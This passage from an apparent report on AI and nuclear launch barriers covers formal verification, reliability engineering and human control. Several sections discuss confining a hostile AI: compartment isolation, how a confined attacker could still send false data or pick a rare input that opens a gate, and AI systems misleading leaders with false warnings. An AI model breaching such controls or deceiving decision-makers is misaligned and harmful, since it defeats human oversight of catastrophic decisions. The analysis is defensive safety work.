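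The whole project took about 25 person-years, though the team thought a repeat would take under ten. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

Later proofs established integrity, a property that matters more for a launch barrier. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, integrity means that no program running on seL4 can change data unless the system's access policy explicitly allows it. Without that permission, an AI in one compartment of the computer could not rewrite the launch gate's software in another.

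seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. These are the main ones:

- The kernel's few hundred lines of assembly code, which deal directly with the hardware, are correct, and so are the 1,200 lines that start it up.
- The hardware works as described, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write straight to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.
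- Secrets do not leak through channels that the model omits, such as the time an operation takes. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this condition.

The developers add that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", since a cosmic ray can change the contents of memory. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

Experience with CompCert, another verified program, supports that advice. CompCert is a compiler that translates C into instructions for a processor, and its developers proved that the translation preserves the program's meaning. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that researchers found 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in CompCert, by testing them with random programs. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing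 found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

The proof remained valid, and the failures came from its assumptions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* therefore overstates the guarantee when it says that formal methods prove "the absence of bugs".

Proofs of small programs are not always cheap either, as figures from Fisher and colleagues show:

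| Verified program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, later version | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 person-years |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one computer | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 person-year |
| RockSalt, which checks that browser code stays in its compartment | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 person-years |

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11, not counting another nine spent on tools.

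### The helicopter trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether such proofs would help real vehicles withstand attack. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The agency hired professional hackers and gave them the source code, the design documents and six weeks for each round of attacks.

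They easily hacked the original quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also broke into the original helicopter's systems and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

The engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common kinds of bug. They proved, among other things, that the aircraft would discard any message without valid credentials. When the hackers returned, they could not break in.

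For the next, harder round, the engineers divided the mission computer, which handles communications and flight plans, into two compartments on top of seL4. One held the security-critical software and the other held ordinary, unverified camera software. The hackers started with full control of the camera compartment. They destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight.

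In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack disabled some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and the defence industry have since adopted the tools.

The hackers were in much the same position as an AI that controls part of a command network and is trying to reach the launch equipment. The trials suggest that engineers could confine such an AI without understanding it, because the proof is about the compartment's walls. Most of the software on the vehicles had no proof. But six weeks of failed attacks is only modest evidence that the walls would stop a faster and more patient attacker, so the case for them rests mainly on the proof.

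In the trials, DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to it. A state that fears sabotage or a compromised supplier cannot assume either. The camera compartment was also allowed to send data to the rest of the aircraft, so an attacker could send false data the same way. The mission software checked those data, but the proof of isolation did not show that they were true. In a nuclear command system, such a channel might carry a false warning or a forged order. The argument connecting the proofs to the security of the whole aircraft also remained informal.

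### Proofs about trained networks

Programmers can explain what each line of a kernel is for because they wrote it. Researchers can prove some things about a neural network, the usual kind of trained model, even though nobody can explain what each number inside it is for.

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It originally relied on a very large table of recommended manoeuvres, which researchers trained 45 small networks to replace. Each network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. In 2017 a team at Stanford University proved several properties of these networks. One was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network will not advise that the way is clear. The team also found an input that violated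 another property.

Checking every combination of inputs was infeasible. If each of the five inputs has 32 bits, there are 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48. Verification programs instead take a range of inputs, such as all distances between one and two kilometres, and calculate limits on what each layer of the network can produce. If the limits on the final output satisfy the property, the program has proved it for the whole range.

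These limits are often too loose. Suppose a network computes x − x, where x is between 0 and 1 and each copy of x arrives by a separate route. The answer is always 0, but a program that treats the routes separately can show only that it lies between −1 and 1. If the program splits the range of x in half and checks each half, the limits shrink to −0.5 and 0.5. More splitting gives tighter limits, but large networks may need more splits than any computer can handle.

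An annual competition tracks progress in neural network verification. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 verification programs solved 94% of 3,373 problems in the main track.

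Some of the networks were far larger than ACAS Xu's, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the problems usually concern small changes to particular inputs. A typical one is to determine whether changing every pixel of a picture by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range could change the network's answer. Two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had to be shrunk to under 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible, and large language models have millions of times as many.

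Verifiers cannot always produce even these limited proofs. One image classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but the leading verifier could prove that the label stays correct under small changes to the image for only 66% of the test images. Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a verifier reports that a property holds.

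For missile warning, specifying the right property is harder than proving it. Engineers might prove that slight noise in an infrared image doesn't change a network's output. They would like to prove that the network reports a missile only when there is one, but nobody can write "there is a missile" as a formula about pixels. A network could mistake sunlit clouds for rocket engines, as the Soviet early-warning system did in 1983, and still pass every test of its resistance to noise.

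### The undecidability argument

Some computer scientists argue that mathematics rules out any guarantee about a sufficiently capable AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) base their version on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and input. Their argument has four steps:

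1. Suppose that someone has a checker that can always tell whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program and input, and write a new program that first runs the original one and then, if it ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when the original one stops.
4. By testing the new program, the checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the checker cannot exist.

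The argument then assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program. It follows that there can be no general method for containing one. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to autonomous weapons.

The proof is correct, but it only rules out a method that works for every possible program. The launch gate is one program with 24 states, and it can be checked in a few minutes by following its rules. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes the same point by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but deny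 that a superintelligence could be restricted in this way.

A launch barrier doesn't require anyone to verify the superintelligence. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a separate judge checks each output of an AI and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. If both the AI and the judge always finish running, the combined system never releases an output that the judge would reject, even if nobody understands the AI. A launch gate would do the same job with a much simpler test. It would check only whether people have turned the keys, and its default would be to do nothing.

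Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that transmits missile launch codes. That is true of the phone and the networks beyond it, but it doesn't affect the gate's output, because no message changes the position of a key. A crew could still receive the codes and believe them.

The argument does count against a more ambitious plan, in which a state lets an AI control launches and relies on a second program to predict whether the AI will act as intended. Real computers have finite memory, so in theory someone could check all their states. But Melo and colleagues note that even a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible states, and that the computer checking them would have to be vastly larger than the one being checked.

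### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than a gate. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only sure way to control highly capable AI is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. They reason that because no AI can prove a mathematical falsehood, people could demand a safety proof with each action an AI recommends and check the proof without trusting the AI. They also claim that people can precisely model the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems".

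Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into a research programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the toy gate, the five rules are the world model and the search through the states is the verifier.

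Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare the situation with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, where the dangers are. Dickson gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

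The objection is more serious where people or living things are involved. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would mean simulating a whole human body for years, when the leading simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says one such proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

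Supporters reply that the programme does not always promise certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues also count an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, while Dickson's essay mostly attacks the stronger claim that failure rates could be zero. Supporters also argue that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a model that treats every unidentified substance as poisonous is inaccurate, but it prevents a poison from being approved by mistake.

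Cautious models work better for chemicals than for people. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, asked how anyone could build a reliably cautious model of human psychology. Assuming that an AI could persuade anyone of anything would be cautious enough, but then the AI could not be allowed to talk to anyone.

Researchers may be able to train world models instead of writing them by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that AI agents learn from experience but that people can still analyse formally, with a measurable error. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, cautions that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe, because errors elsewhere in the system can lead to dangerous decisions. Rare events such as nuclear attacks would be especially hard to learn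 because there are almost no examples.

The most important reply for launch barriers is that a proof can aim for a narrower guarantee. One of Dickson's readers pointed out that supporters also propose guarantees of this kind, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Proving this doesn't require a model of the human body or mind. The table applies the distinction between narrow and broad guarantees to a launch gate, starting with the easiest claim to prove.

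| Claim | What the proof needs | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's rules turn the output on only after two timely key turns | A model of the gate | A complete proof, as in the toy example |
| The gate's software follows those rules | A model of the code and processor | Provable if the hardware works, as with seL4 |
| No launch signal reaches the missile by another route | A complete account of the wiring, radio links and possible faults | Provable for the circuit on paper, but not for the one in the silo |
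| No launch happens unless a leader has decided on it | A way to tell a real decision from a forged one | Provable only if nobody can steal or misuse the codes |
| No leader decides to launch because an AI has misled them | A model of human belief | Nobody has one |

Dickson's objection is weak against the first two claims and strong against the last. An absolute guarantee in the everyday sense would require all five claims to be true.

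### Cheaper proofs

For decades, little was verified, mainly because proofs were expensive. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. In that period, seL4's developers wrote that people are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them.

By late 2026 computers were good at both. AI systems were solving long-standing mathematical problems and writing many of the proofs in a form that a checking program could confirm line by line. They were also building verification tools. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 network competition, was largely the work of Anthropic's Claude models, which two researchers directed over about two months. Vibecheck solved 92% of the main-track problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

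People can use an AI's proof without trusting the AI, because a separate program checks each step. This checker is much smaller than the AI, and it rejects any step that does not follow, whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to deceive. A state could therefore accept a proof about its launch gate from an AI that it would never give access to the gate.

Proofs that take less work to produce would also make it easier to keep a system verified. A proof applies to one version of a program, so every update can invalidate it. The proofs for seL4 grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015, and people had to maintain them. If an AI can redo the proof overnight, engineers have less reason to skip it when they change the software.

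Writing the specification is still hard because it requires people to decide what they want. Fisher and colleagues note that one sentence can define a correct compiler, while defining a correct kernel takes a long document. seL4's developers acknowledge that users may expect the kernel to have properties that no proof yet covers. A gate's specification can be short, but governments have not yet agreed on who must take which actions, and within what time.

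An AI could also draft the specification, but a checker would not detect errors in it. If the draft contained the timer mistake from the toy gate, the AI could produce a flawless proof and the checker would accept it. People who understand launch procedures would have to read every line of the specification and look for cases it omits, which is practical only if the specification is short.

The physical assumptions are no easier to establish than they were in 2009. An AI can prove that a chip's design is correct, but not that the factory followed the design, that nobody swapped the chip on its way to the silo, or that nobody has since added wiring that bypasses it. People have to support those claims with inspections and tests.

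## How other safety-critical engineering treats very rare failures

Inspections and tests can show that a switch rarely fails, but they can't show that it will never fail. Engineers who build airliners, reactors and chemical plants accepted this decades ago. They set a failure rate above zero that society will tolerate, then argue to a regulator that their design meets it.

### What counts as rare enough

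The best-known target, from aviation, is that each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. To match that record, a new design could have one accident caused by such faults per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

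The target still allows some crashes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the target would have about a 10% chance of suffering a given catastrophic failure in 30 years. If 100 different failures were possible, each with that chance, the fleet would suffer about ten on average over the same period.

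IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in most industries other than aviation and medicine. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, explains that the standard broke with the older practice of trying to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong. Engineers instead estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. The standard has four integrity levels, and the fourth is the strictest.

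Some systems work continuously, so engineers measure their failures per hour. A reactor protection system stays idle until something goes wrong and it has to shut the reactor down, so engineers measure its failures per demand, where a demand is any occasion when it has to act.

| System | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|
| Airliner, each kind of catastrophic failure | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |
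| IEC 61508 top level, continuous operation | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1 billion hours |
| IEC 61508 top level, operation on demand | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 demands |
| Protection system of the Sizewell B reactor | 1 in 10 million demands |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor | 1 in 1 billion demands |

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) give the two reactor figures in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and find it discouraging that the requirement became 100 times stricter in 20 years while the ability to check whether it was met hardly improved. The Walske criteria for nuclear warheads are targets of the same kind.

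A launch barrier would need a target failure rate per demand, where a demand is a launch signal that people have not authorised. If a state will tolerate one wrongful launch in a million years and expects one such signal to reach the barrier each year, the barrier may fail on no more than one demand in a million.

### Why testing runs out

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). This chance is about 5% when rn is 3, so a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than about a 5% chance of getting through an n-hour test without a failure. A tester who has seen no failures in n hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

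| Claim to support | Failure-free testing needed | Time with one copy running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| Under 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| Under 1 failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| Under 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut the last figure to 340 years. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that nobody could measure such low failure rates by experiment. They listed arming nuclear warheads among the software uses for which this should cause concern.

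Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit in the same year by considering how confident a tester should be in a system that has not yet failed. A tester who knows nothing about a system beforehand and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

Finding and fixing bugs does not get around the limit either. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so those that remain seldom appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

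Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. They set this case aside because the systems they cared about, such as flight controls, handle many inputs every second.

A launch gate, however, is such a system. Its software could go through three million simulated demands in under an hour at 1,000 a second, enough to support a claim of one failure in a million demands. Littlewood and Strigini agree that fast, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible. They add that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks the answers is right. The simulated demands must also resemble the real ones. The gate's keys, switches and wiring would wear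 out long before three million tests.

### How regulators handle the limit

Aviation regulators keep the one-in-a-billion target but do not ask anyone to prove that software meets it. They require stricter working practices for more critical software, such as fuller reviews and tests, and certify the result. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrase this position as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method" because nobody can demonstrate it. Some readers called this paraphrase a caricature. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, the first airliner to depend so heavily on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of the authority admitting that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

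Airliners have nevertheless proved very safe, which is the best argument for this approach. But their safety record cannot confirm that they meet the target. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. Even if a particular failure never happened in those hours, the upper limit on its rate would be about three per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target.

A developer's past success is also weak evidence. If a method has produced a good enough system in each of ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives an 11 in 12 chance that the eleventh system will be good enough.

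British nuclear regulators instead limit how reliable an operator may claim a system is. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guidance for its inspectors, generally assumes that a computer-based system may fail on three demands in ten unless its owner can justify a better figure. To justify one, the developers have to show that they worked to a high standard at every stage, and a separate team has to examine the finished product with different methods. Even then, the best figure ONR considers justifiable for any single computer-based system is one failure in 10,000 demands.

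Littlewood and Strigini reject using one figure as the limit for every system. Some reactor protection software needs only a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves huge connected networks, and the evidence people can collect about them is very different. This objection supports the case for a simple launch gate, but the gate's designers would still have to produce the evidence.

### Sizewell B

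Sizewell B was the first nuclear power station in Britain to use software for its main protection system. Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, reports that a British Computer Society task force considered it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of about 100,000 lines. The task force suggested improving the secondary protection system, which used directly wired switches and no computers. The operator replied that its safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

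A minister told Parliament that the computer-based system would protect against all faults and the other system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). This division makes sense arithmetically. If a reactor fault is expected once in 1,000 years and the software fails on one demand in 10,000, an accident is expected once in ten million years. A fault expected every year would need protection 1,000 times more reliable to achieve the same result, and nobody could claim that the software alone was that reliable.

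The target for the whole protection system was one failure in ten million demands. The software could be credited with no better than one failure in 10,000, so the wired system could fail on at most one in 1,000 of the demands that the software missed. The two systems therefore had to fail for different reasons. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that an allowance for common-cause failures, rather than random breakdowns of parts, limited the reliability claimed for each system.

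*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, drew on this experience to make general recommendations. These were to claim only modest reliability for software, isolate the most critical functions and, in some cases, add a very simple backup, possibly without a computer. When the designers of the UK EPR proposed a more heavily computerised plant, ONR raised concerns about its complexity and the independence of its systems. The designers then offered a backup without computers, lower reliability claims for the software, and a link that let the protection system send data to less critical systems but not receive any from them.

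### Why a second safeguard helps less than it should

As with the paired safety devices in a warhead, multiplying the failure rates of two channels gives their joint failure rate only if the failures are independent. If each channel fails on one demand in 10,000, multiplication predicts that both will fail together once in 100 million demands. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both will fail together about once in a million demands, 100 times as often as predicted.

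The next table repeats the calculation for other shares and adds a third channel, on the assumption that a shared cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

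When redundant channels share even a small fraction of their failures, adding more channels barely reduces the chance that all of them fail together. To reduce it further, the designer has to find and remove the shared causes.

Programmers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would share few faults. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

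Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The students made similar mistakes because they found the same things difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can form a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults they examined. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of these faults.

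*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The researchers used three programming languages, and agents and models from several companies. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 such failures were expected. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

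Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped them in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one. A state that asked three AI companies to write the software for a launch barrier would therefore get a more reliable barrier, but nobody could justify estimating its failure rate by multiplying the three individual rates.

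Testing also cannot justify multiplying the failure probabilities of separate program versions. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program share a failure that occurs once in ten million hours. A team that tested the system for 100 years would probably never see it. If the team assumed that the versions failed independently, it would estimate the system's failure rate at three failures in ten billion hours, over 300 times too low.

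Multiplying probabilities is easier to defend in one arrangement. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with one complex channel and one so simple that it may contain no faults. A channel without faults never fails, even in situations where the complex one does. The chance that both fail is therefore at most the chance that the complex channel fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one has a fault. In the chapter's example, each of these is one in 1,000, which gives one in a million. The assessor then adds one in 100,000 for common causes, such as a requirement that both design teams misunderstood. This allowance makes up about nine-tenths of the total risk.

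A launch barrier could follow the same plan. The command network, including any AI in it, would be the complex channel, and the barrier would be a gate simple enough to be formally proved correct. A wrongful launch would require both a false signal from the network and a fault in the gate. The common-cause allowance would still apply, because the network and the gate could both be designed around the same mistaken idea of who may order a launch.

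### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of replacing a physical safeguard with software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients and killed at least three.

In electron mode, the machine aimed a weak beam at the patient. In X-ray mode, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which a turntable moved between the beam and the patient. Without the target, the strong beam could kill the patient. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, interlocks and protective circuits separate from the computer stopped the beam if the parts were in the wrong positions. The Therac-25 relied on software for most of these checks.

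In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a fault in the program made it miss corrections during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the patient received roughly 100 times the intended dose. Another patient died after an overdose in January 1987 caused by a different fault. The program skipped a check of the turntable whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass.

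Nancy Leveson, who had run the 27-program experiment with John Knight, later investigated the accidents with Clark Turner. They found that the Therac-20's software had the same editing fault, but it had only blown fuses because hardware interlocks cut off the beam. Because the interlocks protected patients, nobody realised the software was dangerous, and the makers then reused parts of it in a machine without that protection.

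The makers' safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, but it left out programming errors. After an overdose in 1985, the makers suspected a switch, changed it, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, although they had not confirmed the cause. The final set of repairs included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

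Nuclear modernisation carries a similar danger. If the old locks and switches work well, the engineers who replace them may have no record of the mistakes those devices prevented.

### Do complex systems always fail?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents no matter how well people run them. Such systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning trouble spreads faster than people can understand and stop it. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one introduces parts and connections that can fail in new ways.

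A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which seemed to contradict this because they did dangerous work with very few accidents. The research led to high-reliability theory, which explains their safety records by leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and a willingness to let junior people stop an operation, as on a carrier, where even a low-ranking sailor can halt a landing.

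Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces. These forces had money, discipline, training and many backups, so high-reliability theory should have applied to them. Sagan found many close calls, some of which began with the safety equipment.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the aircraft by driving towards them and flashing the car's lights.

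The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was also part of a safeguard. Its crew watched the base's warning radar so that, if commanders lost contact with it, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If one of the bomber's weapons had exploded near the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

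La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had described how some organisations become unusually reliable and had never claimed that any could avoid all accidents. The record does not settle this dispute. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, which suggests that the precautions worked, but Sagan's cases suggest that luck helped too.

Sagan's evidence is more directly relevant to a launch barrier because it comes from nuclear forces and shows how safeguards can cause problems. It supports building the barrier with few parts and few connections. For example, a key switch wired only to the launch circuit cannot set off an alarm at another base.

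### Where the analogy breaks down

Failure rates describe chance events, but an attacker chooses what to do. Suppose one possible input in a billion opens a launch gate by mistake. If random inputs arrived once a day, the gate would open about once in 2.7 million years. An AI that had studied the design might find that input on its first attempt, so limiting the number of tries, which protects a PAL from guessing, would not help. An attacker can also disable several safeguards at once, even if they would almost never fail together by accident.

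Nuclear forces also have very little experience to learn from. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and each one tests the equipment in real use. No state has ever ordered a nuclear missile launch in war. Crews practise often and militaries fire unarmed missiles, but both cover only situations planners have thought of.

Secrecy makes it harder to learn from past accidents. Investigators publish reports on airliner crashes, so one airline's accident can lead to changes on every aircraft of that type. Hospitals that used the Therac-25 lacked this protection, since its makers told staff in Tyler that they knew of no other overdoses. Nuclear states hide much more. The memo about the single switch that prevented an explosion at Goldsboro became public in 2013, 52 years after the accident, so foreign engineers could not learn from it before then.

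Operators can put a reactor in a safe state by shutting it down. If they do so unnecessarily, the owner loses some electricity, so designers can let any one channel of the protection system trigger a shutdown. A launch gate has no such state, because the always/never requirement also counts blocking a genuine order as a failure. If each of three channels wrongly blocks one genuine order in 1,000, a gate that needs all three to approve will block about one in 333. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because protection from the enemy requires sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed for protection from faults.

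Airliner flight controls are a closer comparison, since they cannot shut down in mid-air. Designers can deal with this by letting a majority of channels decide. If the channels failed independently, a launch gate that opened when two of its three channels agreed would wrongly block only about three genuine orders in a million. But an attacker would need to take over only two channels instead of three.

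## Launches ordered by people whom an AI has misled

A launch barrier can work perfectly and still allow a launch that an AI caused. Suppose an AI system malfunctions, or an enemy manipulates it, and it produces a false warning of incoming missiles. The president believes the warning and orders retaliation. Crews authenticate the order and turn their keys. The barrier lets the launch proceed because people have taken every action it requires.

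The American military nearly made a smaller mistake of this kind in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the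 underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Nobody is known to have considered using nuclear weapons. But *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) points out that all of this happened under direct human supervision. The people involved did not stop the error until someone went back to the evidence, and a president with seven minutes to decide might not have time to do that.

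### Nominal and effective control

A launch ordered by a misled president is not an independent launch, because a person decided on it and other people carried it out. If this narrow answer is right, a state that builds a sound launch barrier has kept its promise of human control, and the leader remains responsible for the decision. The remaining problem is then bad intelligence, an old problem that has started wars in which AI played no part.

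The broad answer is that the president had control in name only, because the AI determined what the president believed and that belief made the order almost inevitable. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) warns of "the loss of effective human control" over nuclear decisions, and adds that faster operations could weaken oversight of the plans behind those decisions. On this view, a barrier at the launch step is not enough, and rules must also cover the systems that warn and advise.

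The broad answer describes the danger better, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Many influences shape a leader's beliefs, and no inspector could say which came from an AI. The broad answer might also rule out arrangements that contain no AI. A president with a few minutes to act on a computer's warning has little effective control, even if every program in the chain dates from the 1970s.

A more practical test is whether the person could have discovered the error. That requires evidence that did not pass through the faulty system, time to examine it, and freedom to wait. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had all three. A president considering launch on warning might have the evidence but very little time to examine it.

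The narrow definition is the right one for a launch barrier because a device can detect whether keys have turned but not whether the people turning them believe something false. Effective control is a separate requirement that applies to warning systems, advisers and war plans.

### How an AI could mislead a leader

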